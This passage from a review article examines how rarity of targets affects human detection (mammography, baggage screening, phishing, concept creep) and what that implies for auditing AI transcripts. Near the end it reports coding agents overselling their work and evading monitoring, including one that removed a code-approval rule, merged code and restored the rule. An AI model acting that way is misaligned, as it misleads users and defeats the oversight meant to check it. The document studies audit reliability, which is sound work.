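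The gap is much larger than in the 2005 experiment, but rarity may not explain all of it. Players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, and some of those items may also have been harder to see. The percentages describe each kind of item separately, so a player could encounter illegal items often and still almost never encounter a particular kind.

Prevalence in an audit can be just as uneven. Misbehavior might appear in 1% of conversations, while one form of it appears in one in 10,000. Mitroff and Biggs give a similar example from breast screening, where about 0.5% of cases contain cancer but architectural distortion, a specific sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. If reviewers respond to the frequency of each form, as the players apparently did, the overall rate of misbehavior will be a poor predictor of how many of the rarest cases they miss.

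These experiments also cannot show how people handle targets that are hard to define. Everyone agrees on whether a display contains a T, and checking a single letter takes a fraction of a second. But to decide whether an AI agent exceeded its instructions, a reviewer may have to remember a sentence from 40 messages earlier and compare it with what the agent did. Caruso and colleagues sorted the displays in their analysis into medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, none of which involve reading a conversation.

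## Studies of radiologists and airport screeners

Researchers have also tested radiologists, airport screeners and cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope for signs of disease. In most of these studies, the professionals missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, as people did in the laboratory experiments. Many of the laboratory participants were students or online volunteers, and their misses harmed nobody. The studies of professionals tested whether the miss rate might stay low, however rare targets are, when people are trained and the stakes are real, as when a patient may die because a radiologist missed a tumor.

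### The same mammograms, read twice

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the most realistic test. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms to the ordinary screening work of a large academic hospital. Fifty showed a cancer, and the other 50 came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The 14 radiologists had 5 to 30 years of experience. They had agreed to take part, but the added cases carried fictitious names and histories, and nobody reported recognizing one. Only one radiologist read each case.

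The insertions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which implies that there were roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms over the same period. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session of about three hours.

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic, compared with 12% in the session. Their false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the session (27%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

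The clinic and the session used the same mammograms, so the higher miss rate in the clinic cannot be due to cancers that were harder to see. Each of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six readers in the session, and seven were found by all six. Memory cannot explain the better result either, because Evans and colleagues left out of the comparison any case that a reader had already seen in the clinic.

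Planting known cases also gives a more reliable count of misses than reviewing old mammograms. After a woman is diagnosed with cancer, a reviewer can check whether her previous mammogram already showed it, but the reviewer's judgment depends on whether they know about the diagnosis. Evans and colleagues cite miss rates of about 10% to 35% from such reviews.

The 30% figure is imprecise (95% interval about 19% to 44%) because it comes from 50 cancers, each read once by a radiologist. It also doesn't estimate the hospital's normal miss rate, because the researchers chose cases to cover a range of difficulty and included some mammograms that a radiologist had earlier passed as clear. The review *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) estimates that 10% to 30% of breast cancers are misdiagnosed at screening, so the figure is at the top of that range.

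### What else changed between the clinic and the session

Wolfe suggests in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that low prevalence might cause about half of all misses in breast screening. That estimate holds only if prevalence accounts for most of the gap between the 30% and 12% miss rates, but the two settings also differed in other ways.

In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. They read the cases in one batch rather than over a working day. Evans and colleagues acknowledge these differences but say they could not remove them, because radiologists in the clinic would have noticed at once if even 10% of their patients had cancer, and no radiologist has time to read thousands of healthy mammograms for an experiment.

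The researchers doubt that motivation explains the gap, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because tiredness from three hours of reading should have made the radiologists miss more cancers in the session.

The consequences of a false alarm are harder to dismiss. In the clinic, a radiologist who reports a healthy woman's mammogram as abnormal sends her for further tests, but the same mistake had no consequences in the session. The best cut-off is higher when false alarms do more harm, as it is when prevalence is lower. Misses had no consequences in the session either, so it is unclear whether the overall difference in consequences raised or lowered the cut-off in the clinic. But comparing only the error rates in the two settings cannot separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of these consequences.

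A change in the criterion also does not fully explain the results. The miss and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic. If d′ had stayed at 1.8 while false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen from 12% to only about 17%, rather than to 30%. The other 13 percentage points may be partly chance, because with so few cases a difference in d′ of this size is within the margin of error. Or the radiologists may have looked less thoroughly in the clinic, perhaps because they expected to find nothing or because other work interrupted them.

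The criterion moved by about 0.4. To minimize total errors, counting misses and false alarms equally, a reader with a d′ between these two values would have to shift it by almost 3 as prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, and would then miss nearly every cancer. These radiologists shifted far less, so they still treated rare cancers as worth reporting, but they missed more than twice as many as in the session.

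At a prevalence of 0.3%, about 30 of every 10,000 women have cancer. If radiologists read in the clinic as they did in the session, they would find about five more of those cancers but also wrongly report about 700 more healthy women, or roughly 130 for each additional cancer found. The true number of extra false alarms could be much lower, because the difference in false alarms may be due to chance.

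### Cytologists and new airport screeners

Evans had earlier led an experiment in which two groups of cytologists who screen for cervical cancer, one in Boston and one in South Wales, judged photographs of cells. In the low-prevalence condition, 2% or 5% of the photographs showed an abnormality, and in the other condition half did. The Boston group rated each photograph on a four-point scale from normal to abnormal, and the South Wales group also marked where they saw any abnormality.

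| Searchers | Prevalence when targets were rare | Misses when rare | Misses at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, breast screening | about 1% | 30% | 12% |
| Cytologists, Boston | 2% or 5% | 30% | 17% |
| Cytologists, South Wales | 2% or 5% | 42% | 27% |

The two groups of cytologists saw different photographs, so the higher miss rates in South Wales don't mean that its cytologists were worse. The relevant result is the increase within each group, which a move from a busy workplace to a quiet test cannot explain because both conditions belonged to the same experiment. Although it did not involve real patients, the experiment rules out an explanation that the mammography study left open.

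*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also reports a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners, whom Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested in 2013. Their training is short compared with a radiologist's. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the officers who screen passengers and bags must by law complete 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours on the job, and pass certification tests. Because the screeners tested were new, their results don't show whether years at a checkpoint would make the effect smaller. The results from the radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience are better evidence that long practice does not remove it.

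Experience may still lower the miss rate overall. Security Magazine's *Study Says TSA Screeners are Slow, but Accurate* (2013) describes a search experiment by the psychologist Stephen Mitroff in which officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, searched more accurately but more slowly than members of Duke University. This fits Peltier and Becker's finding that students who searched longer missed fewer rare targets. But comparing professionals with amateurs doesn't measure how rarity affects either group. Screeners may miss fewer targets than students at every prevalence and still miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

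These results come from people searching images. If they also hold for people reviewing transcripts, hiring experienced reviewers and telling them how much depends on their work would help an audit but would not solve the problem of missed rare targets.

### Radiologists whose accuracy did not change

According to Evans and colleagues, Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory ten years before the mammography study and found no change in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of accuracy in radiology. This seems to be the opposite of what the mammography study found.

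To draw this curve, researchers usually ask readers to rate how confident they are that each image shows disease. They then plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off on the confidence scale. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen image with disease a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and rating every diseased image above every healthy one gives an area of 1.

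The area covers all possible cut-offs, so it doesn't depend on the one the reader uses. The reader with a d′ of 2.5 in the earlier table has an area of about 0.96, whether their cut-off makes them miss 11% of targets or 72%.

Gur's result is therefore good evidence that rarity did not make readers in that laboratory much worse at ranking images, but it does not show that they would report the same share of cancers. In 2008 Gur and colleagues reanalyzed their 2003 data and found that readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence. Evans and colleagues consider this change consistent with a shift in the criterion, which would bring the two sets of results much closer together.

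The range of prevalence tested also matters. A laboratory study of radiologists can hardly reproduce the 0.3% prevalence found in screening, for the same reason that Evans and colleagues could not. If an experiment lowers prevalence from 50% to only 10%, the error-minimizing rule raises the criterion by 0.88 for a reader with a d′ of 2.5, compared with 2.32 if prevalence falls to 0.3%. An experimenter who stops at 10% would see less than 40% of the shift expected at 0.3% and could easily miss it in a small group of readers.

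Readers who know researchers are studying them may also search each image more thoroughly than they would at work. That could help explain why d′ appeared to fall in the clinic while accuracy held steady in Gur's laboratory. But it cannot explain the whole effect, because the cytologists were also taking part in an experiment and still missed more of the rare abnormalities. The Boston group gave graded ratings, so asking for a rating instead of a "yes" or "no" does not prevent the misses.

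The choice of measure would matter in the same way if an audit team tested its reviewers. Two reviewers who rank transcripts equally well can have the same area under the curve, even if one reports most of the misbehavior and the other reports only when nearly certain. A team that reported only this measure could not distinguish them. To find out how many cases its reviewers miss, the team needs to measure their hit rate at the cut-off they actually use and at a realistic prevalence.

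### Very rare items in a phone game

Hospital and laboratory studies had too few rare targets to study prevalences far below 1%, but the phone game that Mitroff and Biggs used had enough. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports more than 20 million searches of virtual suitcases between December 2012 and March 2013, while the Association for Psychological Science reports about 200 million. Even at the lower figure, an item in 0.1% of bags would appear about 20,000 times.

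Players found the rarest items only 27% of the time. About half of all the bags contained something illegal, so players had no reason to expect an empty bag and no chance to get used to answering "no" many times in a row. Giving up early is also a poor explanation, since it should have made them miss common items about as often as rare ones. Mitroff told Medical Xpress that players had probably given a low priority to the items they seldom saw.

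Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and this relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. Each halving of the frequency lowered the share of items found by roughly the same number of percentage points. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because detection cannot fall below zero, but it suggests that differences between very low prevalences matter. The straight line that Caruso and colleagues fitted to laboratory results predicts almost no effect from such differences.

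The game's makers may have made the hardest items the rarest, so the close fit does not prove that frequency caused the misses. If difficulty had varied independently of frequency, the results should have scattered more widely around the line. So either the items differed little in difficulty, or the rarer items were harder. An experimenter could find out whether rarity itself causes misses by showing the same item often to some players and rarely to others.

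Mitroff told the Association for Psychological Science that the team had replicated the effect several times and had data from about 1.5 billion trials by then. More data from the same game make the pattern more certain but do not remove a bias in how its makers chose the items.

Researchers can use a game to measure how detection changes across a range of target frequencies that no laboratory could practically test, but not to estimate what share of guns a trained officer would miss at a checkpoint, where the images, time pressure and consequences all differ. Slides from the TSA describe a more professional-looking version of the same game, intended for collecting data on how well officers search. That version would at least test officers instead of anonymous players, though still without passengers waiting.

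### Covert tests at airports

In covert tests, undercover agents try to carry mock weapons or bombs through a real checkpoint. The officers do not know they are being tested, which avoids the main weakness of laboratory studies. Police Magazine (2007) reports that screeners failed to find fake bombs or bomb parts in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles airport and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. With so few tests, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points. The trade publication IFSEC Global gives a failure rate above 70% for tests with mock knives, guns and explosives. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that 95% of the dangerous items got through in an internal Department of Homeland Security test in 2015.

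These figures are strong evidence that checkpoints missed most of the items in those tests, but they do little to show that rarity was the reason, because nobody sent the same items through the same checkpoints when weapons were common. Testers also choose what to bring and how to hide it, and a well-hidden bomb part might get through even if such items were common. In the Los Angeles and Chicago tests, agents posing as passengers carried bombs hidden on their bodies, so some of the failures may have happened during body searches rather than at X-ray screens.

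Researchers have used a 95% miss rate among baggage screeners to illustrate different problems. Peltier and Becker cite it in a discussion of rare targets. A study described by Live Science suggests that screeners may also miss items because people tend to overlook a second or third item after finding the first. For example, a screener might find a water bottle and then miss a knife in the same bag, even if knives are common.

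Working conditions probably contribute to misses too. Donnelly and colleagues note that screeners often spend only about six seconds on a search while passengers wait in line. When Brussels airport tried moving its screeners to an area away from the checkpoint, their success rate rose by 16%, according to Live Science. Weapons presumably did not become more common in passengers' bags after the move, so noise and distraction may have caused some of the earlier misses.

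It is also unclear how rare threats seem to the screeners themselves. Some airports project images of fake threats onto the X-rays of real bags, so screeners see apparent threats more often than real weapons occur. A covert test records whether an item got through, but not how often the officer had recently seen something like it.

An audit team could run a similar test by hiding ten difficult cases among its transcripts. If reviewers passed nine of them as harmless, the team would know its reviewers miss cases of that kind. To find out whether rarity was the reason, the team would have to give the same ten cases to comparable reviewers in a set where misbehavior was common, with the same instructions and reading time.

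## Experiments on reading and classifying, and the opposite effect of rarity

A baggage screener looks for one object among many, while someone reading an email or a research proposal judges it as a whole, which is closer to what a reviewer does with a transcript. Researchers have run fewer experiments on judging whole texts, and the results disagree more than those from experiments with images. When targets were rare, people in some experiments missed a larger share of them, while people in others began to report items that they would earlier have passed as harmless.

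### Phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful attachments or giving away private information. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had students handle 300 emails in a simulated office job. Phishing attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), the students first had a short training session on phishing and knew the study was about detecting it, but not how common the attacks would be. They could download attachments, reply with attachments of their own, or report an email as suspicious.

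Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, the same pattern that Mitroff and Biggs found in their phone game. But many curves would fit three attack rates, and the result for the lowest rate is imprecise. The study had 30 students according to the survey and 33 according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). If a third of them worked at each rate, about 11 students received three attacks each at the 1% rate, and the result for that rate would depend on about 33 attack emails.

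Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which a better email filter makes the remaining attacks rarer and the user more likely to fall for one that gets through. In an audit, the conversations that a classifier did not flag are like the emails that pass such a filter. If the result carries over to transcripts, a better classifier would make reviewers worse at finding the targets it missed.

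Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, ran three experiments in which people classified emails as legitimate or not legitimate. In one experiment, people appeared to become worse at telling phishing from ordinary email when phishing was rare, which is a fall in d′. In visual search, rarity mainly changes the criterion instead. The result is hard to interpret because participants detected phishing at close to chance level in all three experiments, although they were confident in their answers. When people can barely tell the two kinds of email apart, their miss rate mostly depends on how often they answer "phishing".

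A later attempt to replicate the effect failed. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), a master's thesis, used real emails, and more of them, and randomly assigned people to a phishing rate of 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%. Miss rates, criterion and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. The study could have missed a real effect, because a person who sees one phishing email in every hundred provides very little data on misses. Even so, the evidence for the low-prevalence effect is much weaker for email than for images.

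The share of phishing emails in training may also affect how people judge emails later. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on emails that were 25%, 50% or 75% phishing, then tested them on new emails that were 20% phishing. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that more frequent phishing in training changed both people's d′ and their general readiness to call an email phishing. Reviewers who learn a definition from a training set that is half targets might carry a similar bias into their first real transcripts.

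### Widening a category as its members become rare

Whether an email is phishing has a definite answer, because the sender either meant to deceive or did not. Many judgments in an audit are less definite, and for these, rarity can have the opposite effect.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that were purplish and that they had rejected at the start. Students who kept seeing 50% blue dots did not change their standard.

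This is an example of prevalence-induced concept change, the shift toward leniency mentioned earlier. It still occurred when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they instructed and paid students to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed the range of colors they called blue.

The researchers then tested a judgment much closer to an audit. They asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals of about 25 words each. Earlier, several hundred people had rated whether researchers should be allowed to run each study, and Levari and colleagues used the average ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

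For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the others, it fell in steps from a third to about 4%, or about three of the last 72 proposals. By the end, the second group rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the first group's judgments of them had not changed.

The students who rejected more ambiguous proposals were inconsistent, because a proposal's chance of approval depended on when it came up. They were not necessarily wrong, since reasonable people can disagree about the itching plant. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found a similar widening when people judged whether symptoms amounted to mental illness, though the effects were small.

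People who widen a category lower their criterion, so they miss fewer targets and give more false alarms. This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations with 100 targets, a reviewer who wrongly reports an additional 1% of the harmless conversations adds 999 false alarms, about ten times the number of targets.

Levari and colleagues suggest that concept change may keep organizations from noticing that they have reduced a problem. If this carries over to audits, a company whose new model deceives users less often might see no improvement, because its reviewers have begun to count milder statements as deception. If the new model were worse, the reviewers might narrow what they count as deception and hide some of the increase.

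### How feedback changes the direction

People in the 2005 baggage experiment learned after every answer whether they had been right, but people in the dot experiments by Levari and colleagues did not. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference explains the opposite results. Online participants did the dot task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 dots. The 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more dots blue when they did not. Their d′ stayed about the same.

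A second experiment, in which 48 people classified shapes as rounded or bumpy, gave similar results, except that people who had already done the version with feedback did not widen the category in the version without it. They seemed to keep the strict standard they had just learned.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback track their mistakes, while people without it can track only their answers. Suppose someone judges 100 items and gets 10% of the targets and 10% of the other items wrong.

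| Targets among 100 items | Misses | False alarms | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 18 |

When targets become rare, nine of this person's ten mistakes are false alarms. With feedback, the person will probably try to avoid false alarms by answering "yes" less often. Without feedback, the person sees only that their "yes" answers have dropped from 50 to 18. They may think they have become too strict and start accepting doubtful items.

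Feedback had a similar effect when people had to search for the target. Cox's *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (May 2026) reported two experiments in which people looked for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed them more often, while the 98 who received none gave more false alarms but did not reliably miss more targets. This fits the larger criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues found in searches with feedback after every answer.

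### Blood cells and faces

Prevalence-induced concept change appears less reliably when the category has a clearer standard. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals whether photographs of white blood cells showed blast cells, which can be a sign of leukemia. The standard was only moderately clear, since the three specialists who had classified the 748 photographs agreed on 547 of them. Prevalence fell from 50% to 20% partway through, and nobody told the participants how common the cells would be.

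With feedback, both professionals and novices became stricter as blast cells became rarer, but the professionals' criterion changed less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Among novices who began without feedback, the average criterion went from 0.04 to −0.09, a small move toward leniency that could easily be due to chance.

The professionals were already strict when they began without feedback, with an average criterion of 0.37. Lyu and colleagues suggest that they may have brought this habit from jobs where blast cells are rare. Novices could acquire a similar habit within one experiment. After a block with feedback in which 20% of the cells were blast cells, they moved to a block without feedback in which half were. Their criterion stayed at about 0.9 for all 120 photographs in the block without feedback, although blast cells had become common again. Audit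 reviewers might likewise stay strict if they moved from a random sample to a queue of flagged transcripts and nobody told them which of their answers were wrong.

When people judge whether two photographs of faces show the same person and get no feedback, the rarity of targets has not shifted their judgments in a consistent direction. Lyu and colleagues summarize three sets of results in which participants did not know the prevalence. Papesh and colleagues found slightly fewer misses and more false alarms when targets were rare, which is a small concept change. Davis and colleagues also found a shift toward leniency, but Weatherford and colleagues found no significant change. Experiments on faces and fingerprints that did give feedback have produced the low-prevalence effect.

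Expertise may also affect which way rarity shifts responses. In *Hip fracture or not*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. The evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.04), and the professionals and novices in the blast-cell study did not shift in opposite directions.

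### Road hazards and the kind of feedback

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested several kinds of feedback. They showed drivers dashboard camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each clip contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in the other. Each group of 16 people received a different kind of feedback.

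| Feedback | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at 4% prevalence | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback on individual answers, the low-prevalence effect nearly disappeared, and the remaining difference was not significant. People who received full feedback missed more of the rare hazards than people who received none. The groups were small, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain. If the same pattern holds for transcripts, an audit team that told reviewers about every mistake could make them miss more misbehavior, because most corrections would be about false alarms. Giving feedback only after misses would avoid that, but a team can do this only on transcripts for which it already knows the answer.

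Rarity also raised the miss rate at lower prevalences. In another experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, 32 people who received feedback after every answer missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%, though each person saw only five hazards at the lower rate.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that people missed even highly dangerous hazards more often when hazards were rare. They combined the earlier results with ratings from 48 other drivers of how dangerous each clip looked. This is only weak evidence that reviewers would miss severe misbehavior in a transcript, because the participants saw the road for a third of a second, while reviewers can read at their own pace.

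Lyu and colleagues point out in the blast-cell paper that people can also become stricter without feedback if they know the prevalence. Trueblood and colleagues found this when they told participants the prevalence before each block, and the radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested in a clinic knew from their work that few women have cancer. But when Kosovicheva and colleagues told the drivers before the 4% session that hazards would be relatively rare, those without feedback did not become significantly stricter. This may be because the drivers heard no exact figure and had only that session to get used to rare hazards.

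### Which way reviewers might drift

Reviewers in an audit get little feedback and often apply a category with a vague boundary, such as "deceptive". In these experiments, people in that position either kept the category the same or widened it. But reviewers usually also know that misbehavior is rare, which could make them apply the category more strictly. None of the experiments involved transcripts, so the claim that reviewers could drift in either direction is an inference. The direction may also depend on the category. A reviewer might start to count exaggerations as deception but apply the same standard as before to an agent that ran commands on someone else's server.

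The direction of rarity's effect greatly affects the result of an audit. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and a criterion of 0.75 reads 10,000 conversations, of which 100 contain misbehavior.

| Reviewer's criterion | Targets found | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.25 | 84 | 661 | 7.5% |
| Stays at 0.75 | 69 | 225 | 2.9% |
| Rises to 1.25 | 50 | 61 | 1.1% |

The true rate is 1%. The strictest reviewer reports almost exactly that rate but misses half the targets, and more than half of the conversations they report are harmless. The most lenient reviewer finds the most targets but reports more than seven times the true rate. A team that compared reviewers only by reported rate could therefore choose the one who misses the most targets.

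A rise of 0.5 is plausible, because the drivers with full feedback shifted by 0.75. A fall of 0.5 is larger than any change in the blast-cell study without feedback, so the first row is probably an extreme case. Even a fall of 0.1 would add about 60 false alarms in this example, but only about three hits.

A team can measure the drift by giving its reviewers one set of transcripts near the start of an audit and a comparable set near the end. Half the reviewers should receive the sets in the opposite order, so that the team does not mistake a difference between the sets for drift. Each set needs borderline and harmless transcripts as well as clear targets. Clear targets alone would show whether reviewers had begun to miss more, but not whether they had begun to report conversations they would have called harmless at the start.

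## What has been observed when people review AI output

No published experiment seems to have varied how often an AI misbehaves in the conversations people review. The claim that reviewers miss a larger share of misbehavior when it is rare is therefore still an inference from other kinds of search. The time required may be one reason for the gap. Such an experiment needs each person to encounter about 80 targets. At two minutes per transcript, that would take just over five hours if half the transcripts contained a target, but 133 hours if 2% did.

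People who use AI describe something like the low-prevalence effect. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users, one of whom checked an AI's work at first but stopped once it was doing a good job. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. Neither source measured the effect. Some interviewees also skipped checks on purpose when little was at stake, which can be a sensible way to save time.

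The nearest experiments asked people to check AI output that contained errors, but did not compare common errors with rare ones.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

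The programmers caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The share ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Confidence was a poor guide to success, since in 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code.

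Some participants ran only generic checks that could not expose the defect, while others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Eye-tracking studies of image search found a similar mix of errors.

Two thirds of the agent's programs contained a defect, so the study shows that silent defects are hard to find, but not that rarity made them harder to find. The order of the tasks is weak evidence about rarity. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Perhaps the failure made people more careful and one correct program undid that, much as correct "nothing here" answers may shorten later searches of images. But the one-in-11 figure comes from only six people, and participants overall caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

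### Web tasks and messages to patients

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, on three tasks at once. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 had wrong results, so errors were common here too. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the agent had added only two. A reviewer who relies on an agent's summary of its own work could make the same mistake.

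The other two studies tested different ways of presenting the agent's work. The final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (g = −0.65, on the scale used for the pooled laboratory results), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared displays, not error rates, so these results cannot show how the rarity of errors affects people's ability to find them.

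Errors were less common in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a serious error. One draft had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. The other two missed signs of a possible blood clot and of a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child.

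When 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, each of the four errors got past 13 to 15 of them, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI.

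An error rate of 22% would count as rare in the laboratory experiments, many of which used a similar or lower prevalence for their rare condition. But it is about 220 times the rate of misbehavior in the earlier example of 100,000 conversations. Biro and colleagues suggest that because most drafts were fine, the physicians may have suffered a vigilance decrement, in which people detect less the longer they work on a task, though eighteen messages is a short task. Like the programming study, the experiment shows that people miss many errors in AI output, but it cannot show how much rarity contributed, because no group reviewed a set in which errors were more common.

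### Measuring misbehavior in real coding sessions

In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Unlike researchers who plant errors, they had no answer key. Some sessions came from their own organization and others from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents.

The researchers looked for two behaviors, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than it is. It evades monitoring when it weakens the checks on its own work without permission. In one session, an agent removed the rule that someone else had to approve its code, added the code to the main version of the project, then restored the rule.

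The researchers first read individual sessions and wrote a detailed definition of each behavior, with help from an AI model. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, then applied the definitions. The researchers tested the definitions on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read some of the cases the judge marked as severe, and compared its labels with human labels on a small set of transcripts. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against every severe label, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the definitions again.

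The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user had set explicit rules for reviewing code, which gave the agent checks to evade.

This procedure is much better at catching the judge's false alarms than its misses. People mostly read sessions that the judge had marked as severe, so severe cases made up far more than 2% of what they read, and they would seldom have seen one that the judge had passed as harmless. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain about two severe cases of each kind. People would have to read about 4,200 random sessions to find 80 cases of severe monitor evasion.

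The researchers also do not report that a second person independently labeled the hand-labeled transcripts. By contrast, when Dissanayake and colleagues sorted participants' messages and test code by strategy, a second researcher independently coded 24% of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of that portion.

The judge probably missed some kinds of misbehavior more often than others. The researchers found "lying by omission" harder to detect than active misbehavior, because a judge had to check the entire transcript. For example, an agent might report that code was ready to merge without mentioning that it had never started the required review.

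*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. The judges were given pairs of notes that differed by a single error, and the study measured how often they gave the faulty note the lower score, where chance would be 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but from 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. By contrast, the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. Human reviewers might therefore catch some of the cases that an AI judge misses, but only if the team gives them transcripts that the judge did not flag.

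Human and AI reviewers can also find errors at very different rates in the same material. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. It is impossible to tell from the two rates alone whether the clinicians overlooked errors, which would make the first figure too low, or the automated reviewer raised false alarms, which would make the second too high.

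### How transcripts differ from images

Without a direct experiment on how rarity affects reviewers, the best guide is a feature-by-feature comparison of transcripts with images. The table gives the likely direction of each feature's influence when misbehavior is rare. Every entry is an inference from the models and from experiments on other material.

| Feature of transcripts | Decision criterion | Quitting threshold |
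|---|---|---|
| Length | Higher for each single action | Lower |
| Skimming | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence spread over many turns | Higher | Little direct change |
| Open-ended list of targets | Higher for unfamiliar kinds, lower for vague ones | Unclear |
| Self-paced reading | Little change | Free to move either way |
| Little feedback | Rises less than with feedback, or falls | Probably lower |

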